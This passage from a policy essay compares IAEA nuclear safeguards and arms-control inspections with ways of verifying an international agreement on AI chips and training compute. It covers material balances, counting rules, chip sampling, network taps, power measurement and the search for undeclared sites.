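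### The material balance

Inspectors look for missing material with the same sum a shopkeeper uses at stocktaking:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

At a site that handles only separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the amount of nuclear material unaccounted for should be zero, and the IAEA treats any other figure as a problem to investigate. Plants that handle powders and liquids almost never get zero, because every measurement is slightly wrong and some material sticks to the equipment.

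Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and ends with 560 kg. The balance is 40 kg short, or five significant quantities. The IAEA expects an error of about 1% when a plant of this kind closes its balance. On 8,000 kg that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so the 40 kg could easily be a measurement error.

If inspectors raised the alarm at every shortage, they would constantly accuse honest operators. To keep false alarms to 5%, they would have to ignore shortages below 1.645 times the error, or about 132 kg. They would be 95% sure of raising the alarm only if the true loss were at least twice that, or about 263 kg. If someone took 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would be about 6%, barely higher than the 5% chance if nobody had taken anything.

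Marvin Miller of MIT did this calculation in 1990 for Japan's planned Rokkasho plant and got 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities (Lyman 2005, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*). Rokkasho has still not opened. The operator expects to extract its first plutonium in the second half of fiscal 2027 and to reach 3.2 tonnes a year in fiscal 2030 (International Panel on Fissile Materials 2026, *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho*). At that rate, the same formula gives a detectable loss of 105 kg. At full capacity, the plant would separate 6.6 tonnes a year (Takubo and von Hippel 2023, *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again*), and the detectable loss would be 217 kg.

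Lyman gives an example of such doubts. By 1994, the operator of a fuel plant at Tokaimura, Japan, could not account for 69 kg of plutonium. The operator believed that the plutonium was stuck inside the equipment, but its instruments could measure such deposits only to within about 15%, or 10 kg. The IAEA asked it to cut the equipment open, and the operator agreed only after an outside group made the discrepancy public. It then spent $100 million and more than two years reducing the unexplained amount to less than 10 kg. At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium leaked from a pipe for eight months before the accounts showed a problem.

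Cameras and seals partly make up for this weakness. But inspectors cannot meet the agency's own goal at the largest plants using the balance sheet alone, even for a substance they can weigh.

### Counting rules and schedules

Missile negotiators chose to count things the other side could see. SALT I froze the number of launchers, meaning silos and submarine tubes, because satellites could find them, but satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile. Both sides kept fitting several warheads to each missile, so their arsenals grew under the freeze.

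START I, signed in 1991, dealt with this through counting rules. Negotiators assigned each type of missile a number of warheads, which counted toward the total regardless of how many an individual missile carried. Each of the first 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, although it could carry up to 20. Under New START, inspectors checked the real number of warheads on missiles, but every bomber counted as one warhead. The limits also covered only deployed weapons, which Baker explains usually means those ready for launch, so they excluded warheads in storage. Both governments knew that the totals were wrong, but preferred them to accurate totals that neither could check.

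The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to deal with thousands of factories making useful products, so they sorted the chemicals of greatest concern into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and other substances with almost no peaceful use, and a country may keep no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used to make both ink and mustard gas. Plants must declare it if they handle more than one tonne a year. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, and its declaration threshold is 30 tonnes a year.

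Lists go out of date. The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, which determine what companies must report, did not include the Novichok nerve agents when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018. Members added them the following year. Using a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal, because the convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. An AI agreement could likewise set a threshold for declarations and separately prohibit certain uses of any model, however small.

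### What an AI agreement could count

Chips are the candidate most like nuclear material. They are separate items, so a count of them should match the register exactly, as it does for a store of fuel assemblies. But chips differ greatly in speed. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, a common setting for training. Its successor, the B200, performs about 2.25 × 10^15. If a treaty limited only the number of chips, each side would replace its old chips with faster ones, as the missile powers added warheads to their launchers. Negotiators would need a counting rule that weights each chip by its speed.

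A chip register shows how much computing a country could do, but not what it is doing. Lawmakers have therefore preferred to set thresholds for the compute used in each training run. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to carry systemic risk. California's 2025 frontier AI law sets its threshold at 10^26, as did a 2023 US reporting rule that Donald Trump revoked in January 2025.

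Inspectors can look for chips, so a threshold on total operations is easier to check when it is converted into chip-days, by dividing it by the number of operations one chip performs in a day. A chip that runs at 10^15 operations per second and does useful work 40% of the time performs 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400, or about 3.5 × 10^19, operations a day. A run of 10^26 operations therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days, for example 29,000 chips for 100 days.

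The same run needs fewer than half as many newer chips, though the largest runs have also grown. Developers of the leading models rarely publish their computing totals. The research group Epoch AI estimated about 5 × 10^26 operations for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. The last row of the table assumes a run twice that size.

| Training run | Chip | Chip-days | Chips needed for 100 days |
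|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | H100 | 2.9 million | 29,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | B200 | 1.3 million | 13,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | B200 | 6.4 million | 64,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | B200 | 12.9 million | 129,000 |

These figures depend on the precision of the arithmetic. A B200 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so a developer who can train that way needs about half as many chips. An agreement would have to specify how to count 8-bit operations, just as START I specified how to count bombers.

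Accounting for compute raises the same problem as accounting for material at a reprocessing plant, because a small share of a large total can still be significant. A data centre with 100,000 chips of H100 speed would have 36.5 million chip-days to account for each year. If inspectors could not explain 1% of them, the gap would be 365,000 chip-days, enough for a run of about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the European threshold, but only an eighth of the Californian one. To hide a run of 10^26 FLOP, the operator would have to leave almost 8% of the year's chip-days unexplained. A high threshold is therefore much easier to police than a low one, at least at declared sites.

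Of the things a treaty could count, model capabilities are the closest to what governments fear. Baker gives the example of a rule that stops training when a model reaches a set level of skill in cyberattacks, which relies on an objective test of that skill. But testers can measure a capability only after training has produced it, and the result depends on their effort and the tools they give the model. A better scale can settle a dispute over 8 kg of plutonium, but governments have no comparable way to settle whether a model is dangerous. A capability test may therefore serve better as a reason for closer inspection than as the basic unit of a treaty.

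Weights are the worst candidate for a material balance. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Stealing plutonium reduces the stock, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so the balance would show nothing missing. A register of weights could at most record who is supposed to have a model.

### The objection that AI is intangible

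Many critics of the nuclear comparison think that AI has nothing like plutonium to count. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, observe that inspectors can detect even tiny traces of bomb materials, whereas AI is essentially software with uses across society. They conclude that AI would be difficult, if not impossible, to contain. A RAND study of four earlier technologies likewise distinguishes the problems posed by physical assets from those posed by non-physical ones. Kozyulin told Lenta.ru that a comprehensive ban on AI was practically impossible to verify because advanced work is secret and there are so many users.

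Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, writing in AI Frontiers, develop the argument furthest. They describe the non-proliferation system as an export cartel in nuclear materials, which works only because its members control something nobody can get elsewhere. People can copy technical knowledge and trained models indefinitely, and companies have good commercial reasons to spread them. Horowitz and Kahn also point out that even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

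Any AI threshold is harder to justify than the IAEA's "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which is based on the amount needed for one bomb. No amount of compute has an equivalent meaning. Stewart (2023) argues in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* that states must agree on the danger before they will act together, and that nobody had yet established credible paths by which AI could destroy the world. Until governments agree on a danger, a threshold such as 10^26 FLOP is a round number chosen for convenience.

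The usual reply is that chips are as physical as centrifuges. Horowitz and Kahn accept that compute is the closest equivalent to plutonium and that its supply is extremely concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced chips and relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML, while Nvidia dominates chip design. But Horowitz and Kahn argue that this concentration will not last, because Chinese companies have every incentive to catch up, and that large-scale smuggling already undermines export controls.

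Their answer is stronger against a cartel than against a system of declarations. A cartel fails as soon as outsiders can make the product, but a register of chips could still work if China's industry became as capable as TSMC. China would have to declare its own factories' output, as states without nuclear weapons declare material they produce themselves. For a register, the number of factories matters more than their nationality, because a few enormous plants are easier to monitor than hundreds of workshops. Baker's case covers only specialised chips, so it is also narrower than the one Kozyulin rejects. It assumes that ordinary chips cannot be used to get round the rules.

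### How long compute will remain a good measure

Better training methods steadily reduce the compute needed for a given result. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute a language model needs to reach a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months (plausible range 5 to 14). At that rate, a developer could match today's 29,000-chip run with about 3,600 chips in two years and 160 in five. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024. That is about 116,000 chip-days, or 4% of what the 10^26 run would take. A month later, V3 became the basis for a model that competed with OpenAI's best public system.

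Baker suggests lowering the threshold as methods improve, so that it still covers high-risk development. This works for a while, but each cut brings in more and smaller sites, and a cluster of 160 chips could belong to a university department. Better methods also help those with the most chips, so the leading models keep improving. Negotiators would have to decide whether to watch the leaders or everyone able to build a model of a given power. The threshold can stay high or even rise for the first goal, but it has to fall for the second.

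Developers have also moved much of their computing to later stages. After the main training run, they let a model practise on problems with checkable answers, and the finished model may work through a long chain of reasoning before it replies. Epoch AI judged in 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it had put more of its effort into the practice stage. California's law counts this later training toward the total, but not the compute used in answering, which no limit on training can cover. A chip register covers both because both need chips, which is a good reason to count chips as well as training runs.

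Splitting a run across many sites is a smaller threat so far. In 2024 the American company Prime Intellect coordinated computers on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion weights. The run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each piece of text. That is less than a thousandth of the Californian threshold. In 2025 the company used a similar network for the practice stage of a model about three times as large. Hiding a run of 10^26 FLOP this way would still take about 29,000 chips as fast as an H100. A rule that applied only to large buildings would miss these chips, but a register that tracked chips from the factory would show where they had gone.

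Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the hardest case. DeepSeek published the weights of its leading models, and OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025. Horowitz and Kahn argue that if such models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, states will have much less reason to accumulate controlled chips. States can't recall a published model, whatever threshold they set on training, so an agreement would have to act before release. Chips would still limit how many copies someone could run. A criminal could run one copy on a handful of chips, but a government would need data centres to run a million, and inspectors can count data centres.

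## Checking what has been declared

An agreement on chips and training runs would produce long lists of both, which somebody would have to compare with what is in the data centres. The IAEA has done this for nuclear material for about 50 years under comprehensive safeguards agreements. These commit a state without nuclear weapons to declare all its nuclear material and let inspectors check the declarations.

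### A routine inspection

At a plant that makes reactor fuel from low-enriched uranium, for example, inspectors start work before the plant begins operating. The state sends the agency the design plans, including floor plans, and inspectors visit during and after construction to check whether the building matches them. They look for hidden rooms and for pipes that could carry material away unrecorded.

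Once the plant is running, the operator divides it into areas and records what enters and leaves each one. The state passes these accounts to the agency. Inspectors give at least 24 hours' notice before they arrive, and escorts from the host state accompany them. The inspectors check that the operator's books add up and agree with the state's reports, then compare the books with the material. Much of this is simple work, such as counting containers, reading serial numbers on fuel assemblies, or tipping a can to feel whether it weighs what it should.

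A thief could empty a few cans or take a little from many. Inspectors make quick, rough measurements of many cans to catch the first kind of theft, then measure a smaller random sample precisely and send some material to a laboratory to catch the second. According to Baker, the agency aims for a 90 to 95% chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material. Most facilities have a full stocktaking once a year, which at a large plant can take up to ten inspectors one to two weeks.

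Inspectors use seals and cameras so that they don't have to measure everything again at each visit. If the seal on a container is intact and the camera shows that nobody has touched it, the last measurement still holds. Some plants must also declare deliveries as they arrive and keep them for a set time, so that inspectors who come at short notice can check the declarations against the material while it is still there.

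When the figures disagree, inspectors ask the state for an explanation. They may repeat the measurements, sometimes with a production line shut down, or request wider access. The agency reports its findings to the state and publishes its overall conclusions every year.

In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Nuclear Engineering International reported that inspectors spent more than 14,000 days at such places in 2023. That is under five days per check, and about what 64 people work in a year. For 2025, Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 checks in 191 states, nearly 1,400 cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals.

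Baker puts the IAEA's verification budget for 2022 at about $150 million, or about $50,000 for each of 3,000 checks, including headquarters work. The number of checks has hardly changed since 2019, although the agency's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a rising workload and a tight budget.

### How many items to check

Inspectors can rely on samples because a large theft leaves many gaps to find. Suppose a register lists N chips, of which d are missing, and inspectors look for n chips chosen at random. Their chance of overlooking any particular missing chip is 1 − n/N, so their chance of overlooking all of them is about (1 − n/N)^d. If b is the chance of failure they are willing to accept, the number of checks they need is:

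n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

The table applies this to a site with 100,000 chips.

| Chips missing | Checks for a 90% chance of detection | Checks for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 230 | 300 |
| 100 | 2,280 | 2,950 |
| 10 | 20,600 | 25,900 |
| 1 | 90,000 | 95,000 |

Small losses therefore take a very large number of checks to find, but a government planning a secret training run needs many chips. If an operator removed the 29,000 H100s needed for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP from a site with 100,000, about ten checks would be enough to notice. Taking 1,000 chips from each of 29 such sites would not help the government much. The missing chips would be 1% of the total, and 300 checks drawn at random from the combined register would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

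These figures assume that inspectors always recognise a fake. If a dummy chip fools them half the time, they need twice as many checks. They also have to choose the sample themselves, after the operator has handed over its list. Each chip needs an identifier that is hard to copy, or the operator could show them the same chip at two sites. An operator could also explain a missing chip by saying that it had just shipped the chip elsewhere. To prevent this, Baker would borrow the IAEA's rule on deliveries and make data centres keep chips for a minimum period.

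### Inspection between rivals

Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors had to tell banned missiles from permitted ones. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk assembled a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20, so the United States stationed up to 30 monitors there. The Soviet Union could station the same number at a plant in Magna, Utah, which had made motors for a banned American missile.

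The monitors lived near the factory and worked around the clock without going inside. They watched a fence fitted with sensors or cameras. Anything large enough to hold a banned missile had to leave, with advance notice, through one of a few gates, where the monitors measured it, weighed it and, if they still had doubts, X-rayed it.

Baker suggests similar monitoring at the few factories that make advanced chips. In 2023 each of the main manufacturers he looked at reported fewer than 20 modern plants. But the monitors at Votkinsk could ignore any vehicle too small for a missile. A thousand AI chips would fit in a van, so monitors at a chip factory would have to open many more loads.

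New START had no permanent monitors, reportedly because they were expensive and not very useful. Instead, the two sides exchanged databases every six months, listing the type, location and unique identifier of each missile and bomber, and notified each other of changes in between. Each side could also make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. The inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed.

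On a visit to a missile base, the inspectors received a list of how many warheads each missile carried and picked one missile to check. The host opened the missile's front end, keeping the warheads under a soft cover, and the inspectors counted the shapes underneath. If one side had secretly put extra warheads on 10% of its missiles, ten such checks a year would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one of those missiles in the first year and a 96% chance within three years.

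Both governments could accept slow detection because a few extra warheads made little difference to a country that already had more than a thousand. A government that feared a single large training run could not wait three years, since the run might be over in 100 days. A quota of 18 visits a year might still be enough to check an inventory of chips if inspectors could go to any declared site at short notice.

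Baker observes that even a dishonest declaration is useful if it is detailed, because detailed lies are easier to expose. If Russia had reported only its total number of missiles, the United States would have had to know about many bases to prove the total false. Since Russia reported the number at each base in the databases, one visit could have exposed a false number. An AI agreement could get the same benefit by requiring companies to list each chip by serial number and location.

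### What the chips have been doing

Inspectors can learn less from an inventory of chips than from an inventory of uranium. Uranium that is still in its can has not gone into a bomb, but a chip can carry out a forbidden training run without leaving its rack and look the same afterwards.

In 2025 Baker returned to this problem with four colleagues. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list four things that inspectors would have to establish:

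- the operator really did the computing it declared;
- that computing followed the rules;
- the declared data centres did no other large-scale computing;
- no large data centres or collections of chips were missing from the declarations.

A violator will look for the weakest of these checks. If inspectors have a 95% chance of catching a violation at three of the points and a 40% chance at the fourth, the whole system has only about a 40% chance of catching a violator who finds the fourth.

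Inspectors could test whether an operator did the training it declared by repeating part of it. Developers regularly save the state of the model during a training run. Inspectors could pick two consecutive saved versions at random, rerun the segment of training between them on chips they trust, and check whether they get roughly the same result. By the same sampling formula, if 1% of the segments were false, about 300 reruns would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But an operator might be able to construct convincing records of training it never did, and researchers are still developing tests to catch this.

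Inspectors could check the second point, compliance with the rules, by running safety tests on the declared model. They would also need to know that this was the model in use. According to a report on the *AViD Workshop 2026*, current methods appear able to prove which version of a model is running. Companies would have their own reason to want this proof, since it would also reveal whether an insider had tampered with the model.

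Neither method shows what the rest of the data centre was doing. A company with 100,000 chips could truthfully declare a run on 70,000 of them and secretly use the other 30,000 for another run. Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to close this gap.

The first check is to measure the electricity that the chips use. Busy chips draw much more power than idle ones, so a site that uses more than its declared work requires may be running undeclared work. An operator could try to hide this by claiming that the declared run needed all 100,000 chips. Inspectors would then have to show that the run was suspiciously slow for that many chips, which requires knowing how fast it should have been. The researchers list this as an unsolved problem. Measurement error could also conceal small amounts of computing.

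Another option is to attach devices called network taps to the cables between chips or servers. Large training runs involve constant communication among thousands of chips, so records of the traffic could reveal work that the operator had not declared. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that the taps only collect evidence, and that computers elsewhere, cut off from any network, check random samples of it. The system would make later changes to the records detectable, for example by storing a short code calculated from each file. Changing a file would change its code, so the operator could not rewrite a record unnoticed after learning that inspectors wanted it.

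Taps have to be simple enough for both sides to inspect, and Cankaya argues in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that they can be if other machines do the analysis. But the most informative taps would sit next to the chips, on connections built into manufacturers' products, and Baker and colleagues think manufacturers would have to redesign this hardware. Taps further away are easier to install, but they capture less of the traffic and are of little use if it is encrypted and inspectors do not have the key.

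Chips could also keep their own records. Many already have a feature called secure boot, which is supposed to stop them from running unapproved system software. That software could sign a certificate for each job, stating which code and data the chip had used. This would give inspectors the most detailed information, but they would be trusting a chip that belongs to the party they are checking. Such security features have a poor record. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Manufacturers usually cannot repair such faults in chips they have already sold.

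Baker and colleagues also consider evidence from people, gathered through protected whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for its Gemini models. A large secret project would need many such people to keep quiet. Governments could set up interviews and whistleblower programmes fairly quickly because neither requires new hardware. Nobody knows how well they would work against a state that used a small group of loyal staff. As AI takes over more of the research, a secret project will also need fewer people.

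### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified. But they expected that states could get round the chip features, taps and power sensors until researchers had made substantial progress, and they gave no date for that.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged that states could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres but could do so after five years of serious effort. Their scheme relies mainly on simple monitoring hardware in each data centre and a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where they could run tests without exposing each other's secrets. But they expected verification of weapons that use AI to remain limited even after five years.

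They reached this result on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers could spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that armed forces and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work that a treaty might also cover. This makes their conclusion about data centres more persuasive. The five-year figure is still a forecast and depends on governments or companies paying for the work.

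So far this work has been very small in scale. Milton (2026), in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, estimated in August that about 15 engineers worldwide were working on it full time, and that less than £15 million in total had been spent on the technology for international agreements. Milton runs Amodo, a British company that develops such tools, and has a declared interest in more funding. Even if the true figures are several times higher, it would be hard to call this the serious effort that Harack and colleagues had in mind.

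Trials have nevertheless begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also describes a testbed run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks monitoring methods on racks of H100 servers. This is a better test than a demonstration by the developer because the attackers control the test plan and publish the results, including failures.

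According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, Amodo has also assessed the field's progress and found that the algorithms for checking work by recomputation had improved a great deal, but almost nothing else needed for a working system had. It rated physical audits, the installation of taps and the security of the recomputation servers as not on track. Nobody had begun systematic attempts to defeat recomputation.

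Researchers are also working on power measurements. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) cites recordings of the current that H200 chips draw during different kinds of work. Some contain training hidden inside a declared inference job, the sort of deception inspectors would have to detect.

### What inspection would cost

In 2023 Baker roughly estimated that inspecting AI chips would cost less than the IAEA's work, or at any rate less than ten times as much.

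Baker used three measures. The first was the number of visits. The IAEA was making about 2,900 a year, while estimates of the number of large data centres ranged from 100 to 1,000, and only some of those had advanced AI chips. The second was the number of items to examine. Baker estimated that IAEA inspectors examined about 165,000 seals, containers and other items a year. He then assumed that the world had 2.5 billion AI chips and that a serious violation would require using between 10,000 and 100,000 of them for a year. To have a 90% chance of detecting such a violation, inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips.

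The third measure was lost production. Baker assumed that nuclear plants lose two days a year to inspections, which would cost about 0.002% of world output. For AI, he assumed that each check put 100 chips out of use for a day. Even with his extreme assumption that AI chips produced all world output, the loss was only 0.006%.

Some of these assumptions are still very cautious. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023. At that rate, it would take more than 600 years to reach the 2.5 billion chips Baker allowed for. Sales have grown rapidly since, but even a stock of 20 million advanced chips would be less than a hundredth of that number. Similarly, if AI chips produced 5% of world output, the loss from inspections would be about 0.0003%, much less than Baker's figure for nuclear plants.

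The assumption that a violation takes a year is less realistic today. A developer with 29,000 H100s could start and finish a run of 10^26 FLOP between two annual inspections. Monthly inspections would solve this with little extra work. With a stock of 20 million chips, inspectors would need about 19,000 checks a year for a 90% chance of detection each month.

Better training methods could change this result. If they keep improving at the rate Epoch AI estimated, about 160 chips could do the same job five years from now. Inspectors would then need about 3.5 million checks a year to look for so few chips, more than 20 times Baker's estimate for the IAEA. His conclusion holds for the largest runs, but not for an agreement that tries to control a fixed level of capability for many years.

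Monthly visits would also require many more inspectors. One analyst cited by Baker claimed that the number of large data centres had been doubling every five years. If that has continued, the upper estimate is now about 1,500. Visiting each one every month would mean 18,000 inspections a year, six times the IAEA's total. At the agency's average of $50,000 per inspection, this would cost $900 million. That is a large sum for an international body, but it would buy only about 30,000 H100s at $30,000 each, the price that Baker and colleagues use.

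Baker's comparison covers only the cost of checking that chips are present and have not been tampered with. He assumed that the chips already contain reliable features for recording their own work, and treated developing and manufacturing those features as a separate cost. Baker and colleagues later calculated that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion, or 800 times the IAEA's verification budget for 2022. Power sensors and network taps could avoid most of that expense because technicians can add some versions to existing equipment. But precise results might require a separate device for every chip, and manufacturers would then have to produce millions of them.

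## Finding what has not been declared

All these checks cover only declared chips and sites. A government that wants to cheat can follow the rules at its declared sites and do the forbidden work elsewhere, as Iraq did in the 1980s.

### Iraq's other buildings

Twice a year, IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, where Iraq had declared two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Thorne (1992) notes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that these areas took up little more than a quarter of the site. Iraq did much of its secret weapons work in the other buildings. Baute (2004), who headed the agency's Iraq office, writes in *Timeline IRAQ* that the programme went undetected for a decade.

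After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to disclose everything and gave inspectors far wider powers. The first team, in May, easily located most of the declared nuclear material. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the team noticed an electricity supply much too large for one. Veterans of the American wartime bomb project then studied the team's photographs, which, together with new intelligence, pointed to calutrons, machines that enrich uranium with huge magnets. The second team photographed nearly a hundred vehicles carrying the equipment.

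On 7 July Iraq admitted to working on three methods of enrichment and disclosed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. The IAEA treats 10 tonnes as a significant quantity, so the accounts that inspectors had been checking left out almost 40 significant quantities. Iraq had bought some of this uranium from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, so people abroad knew of the sales.

Baker collects several explanations for this gap in the rules, though he warns that experts usually offer them with little evidence. Negotiators in the early 1970s apparently expected national intelligence agencies to find secret plants and report them. They also thought that few states could build a complete set of nuclear facilities alone, and that no government would let inspectors move freely through its territory. Iraq disproved the first assumption and changed what governments would accept. Rafael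 Grossi, later head of the IAEA, compared its effect on safeguards to Chernobyl's effect on safety.

### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA found that its existing agreements allowed some measures it had not been using, such as taking samples to look for traces of undeclared work. It needed new authority for the rest, and in 1997 its Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees it, approved the Additional Protocol, a supplement that each state can choose to accept. The IAEA counted 144 states with a protocol in force in June 2025.

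A state with an Additional Protocol must declare much more than its nuclear material. According to an IAEA fact sheet, the declaration covers every part of the fuel cycle from uranium mines to waste, research on the fuel cycle, and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. It also covers every building on a nuclear site, including those that supposedly contain nothing nuclear. Baute thinks this rule would have stopped Iraq from doing most of its secret work at Tuwaitha.

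Inspectors can visit the additional places at short notice, under what the agency calls complementary access. They normally give 24 hours' warning, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also ask to take samples anywhere else in the country. A state that cannot let them in must try to satisfy them another way, such as by offering a neighbouring location.

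To take a sample, an inspector wipes a cloth over a surface. A laboratory then searches the dust for particles of uranium or plutonium and measures their isotopes. A speck of uranium with more uranium-235 than occurs in nature must have come from an enrichment plant, even if the plant is far away. Xinhua reports that the agency collected nearly 1,000 samples of all kinds in 2025.

Such traces last a long time. In 2019 and 2020 inspectors used complementary access at three places Iran had not declared, and the IAEA found man-made uranium particles at all three. The agency dates the work at one of them, Varamin, to between 1999 and 2003, so the particles had survived for about 17 years.

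Under the older agreements, inspectors could confirm that a state's declaration was correct, meaning that the listed material was where the state said it was. With the protocol, they also try to judge whether the declaration is complete. The IAEA reached that wider conclusion for 75 of the 137 states that had both agreements in force in 2024. For 61 others, it could vouch only for the declared material. These states were not necessarily under suspicion, since an evaluation can take years, but that would be too slow for a treaty on fast-moving technology.

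### North Korea in 1992 and 1993

In its first declaration to the IAEA, in May 1992, North Korea said it had extracted plutonium from damaged reactor fuel once, in 1990. According to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997), the plutonium North Korea presented came to less than 100 grams, far below the 8 kg that counts as a significant quantity.

Inspectors took samples at North Korea's declared reprocessing plant. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an interview series by the American government laboratory PNNL, former inspectors recall that the North Koreans readily agreed to the sampling because they did not know how much it could reveal.

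Plutonium and the waste from which it was separated should have matching isotopes, and these did not match. Laboratories can also work out when somebody separated a batch. Reprocessing removes the element americium, which then builds up again as one isotope, plutonium-241, decays with a half-life of about 14 years. If R is the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241, the age in years is:

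t ≈ 20.6 × ln(1 + R)

A ratio of 5% means that about one year has passed, and a ratio of 16% means about three. All plutonium from a single operation should give the same age. The agency's analyses of the North Korean material suggested several operations.

Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that the declared plutonium and waste were like two gloves that did not match (IAEA, 1993). There had to be other plutonium and other waste, but the samples could not show whether the missing plutonium was grams or kilograms. Waste was the better thing to look for because of its volume. Blix said that each kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, so a significant quantity (8 kilograms) would leave 1,600 cubic metres, well over half the volume of an Olympic swimming pool.

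The United States gave the agency satellite images of two structures at the Yongbyon nuclear centre that looked like waste stores. Agency officials had visited one of them in September 1992 and seen a one-storey building with military equipment inside. The images, taken during construction, showed that the building also had a lower floor. In February 1993 the agency's staff showed the images to its Board in a closed session.

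The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records that on 9 February Blix demanded a special inspection, which gives inspectors access beyond their routine rights. Every standard safeguards agreement allowed such inspections, but the agency had never before used one to enter an undeclared site. North Korea refused, saying that both sites were military. The Board backed Blix on 25 February, and on 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement.

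The inspectors showed within about a year that North Korea's declaration was false, starting with evidence from a site the country had itself declared. But the agency could not force its way into the two buildings, and at the end of 1995 it still did not know how much plutonium was missing.

### Relying on other people's spies

North Korea also objected that the agency had used information from a third party. It accused agency officials of having "joined in a plot" by a hostile state. The agency answered that its doubts had first come from its own samples, and that it could not ignore what it knew about the two sites.

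This was a good answer in 1993, but the agency often has no such samples to start from. It has a thorough process for declared facilities and nothing comparable for undeclared ones, and Baker concludes that tips from national intelligence agencies appear irreplaceable for finding secret sites. Intelligence services share what they know voluntarily, so they can choose not to report on friendly countries. An inspectorate could therefore treat every tip fairly and still end up investigating mainly the rivals of countries with good satellites.

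Tips can also be wrong. Agency officials visited another suspected North Korean site in September 1992 and found that it had nothing to do with nuclear work. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, several governments insisted that Saddam Hussein had restarted his weapons programmes. The agency had made 247 inspections at 147 sites and correctly reported no evidence of renewed nuclear activity. Baute attributes this to the agency answering to 137 member states, whereas a national analyst may feel pressure from a single political leadership. He also complains that informants could embellish or invent stories that nobody could check.

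An inspectorate can protect itself by using a tip only to decide where to look, then basing any accusation on evidence it has gathered itself. This requires access, which is why Baker thinks tips became really useful only with the Additional Protocol. It also requires keeping what inspectors learn away from the agencies that sent the tips, which the UN failed to do in Iraq.

The problem would be worse in an agreement between the United States and China. Much of the secret information about Chinese data centres would come from American intelligence, and much of the secret information about American ones would come from Chinese intelligence. Each government would know that the accusations against it came from its rival. The inspectorate would need its own sources, even if they revealed less than a spy's.

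### Evaluating a whole state

The IAEA now combines its evidence in what it calls a state evaluation. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes three streams of information. The first is the state's own declarations and any extra reports it supplies. The second comes from the agency's inspections, samples and cameras. The third is everything else, including news, scientific papers, satellite images and reports from other states. Analysts compare the streams and draw a conclusion about each country roughly once a year. Checking material accounts is still central to the work, as the IAEA (2014) assured members who worried about the change.

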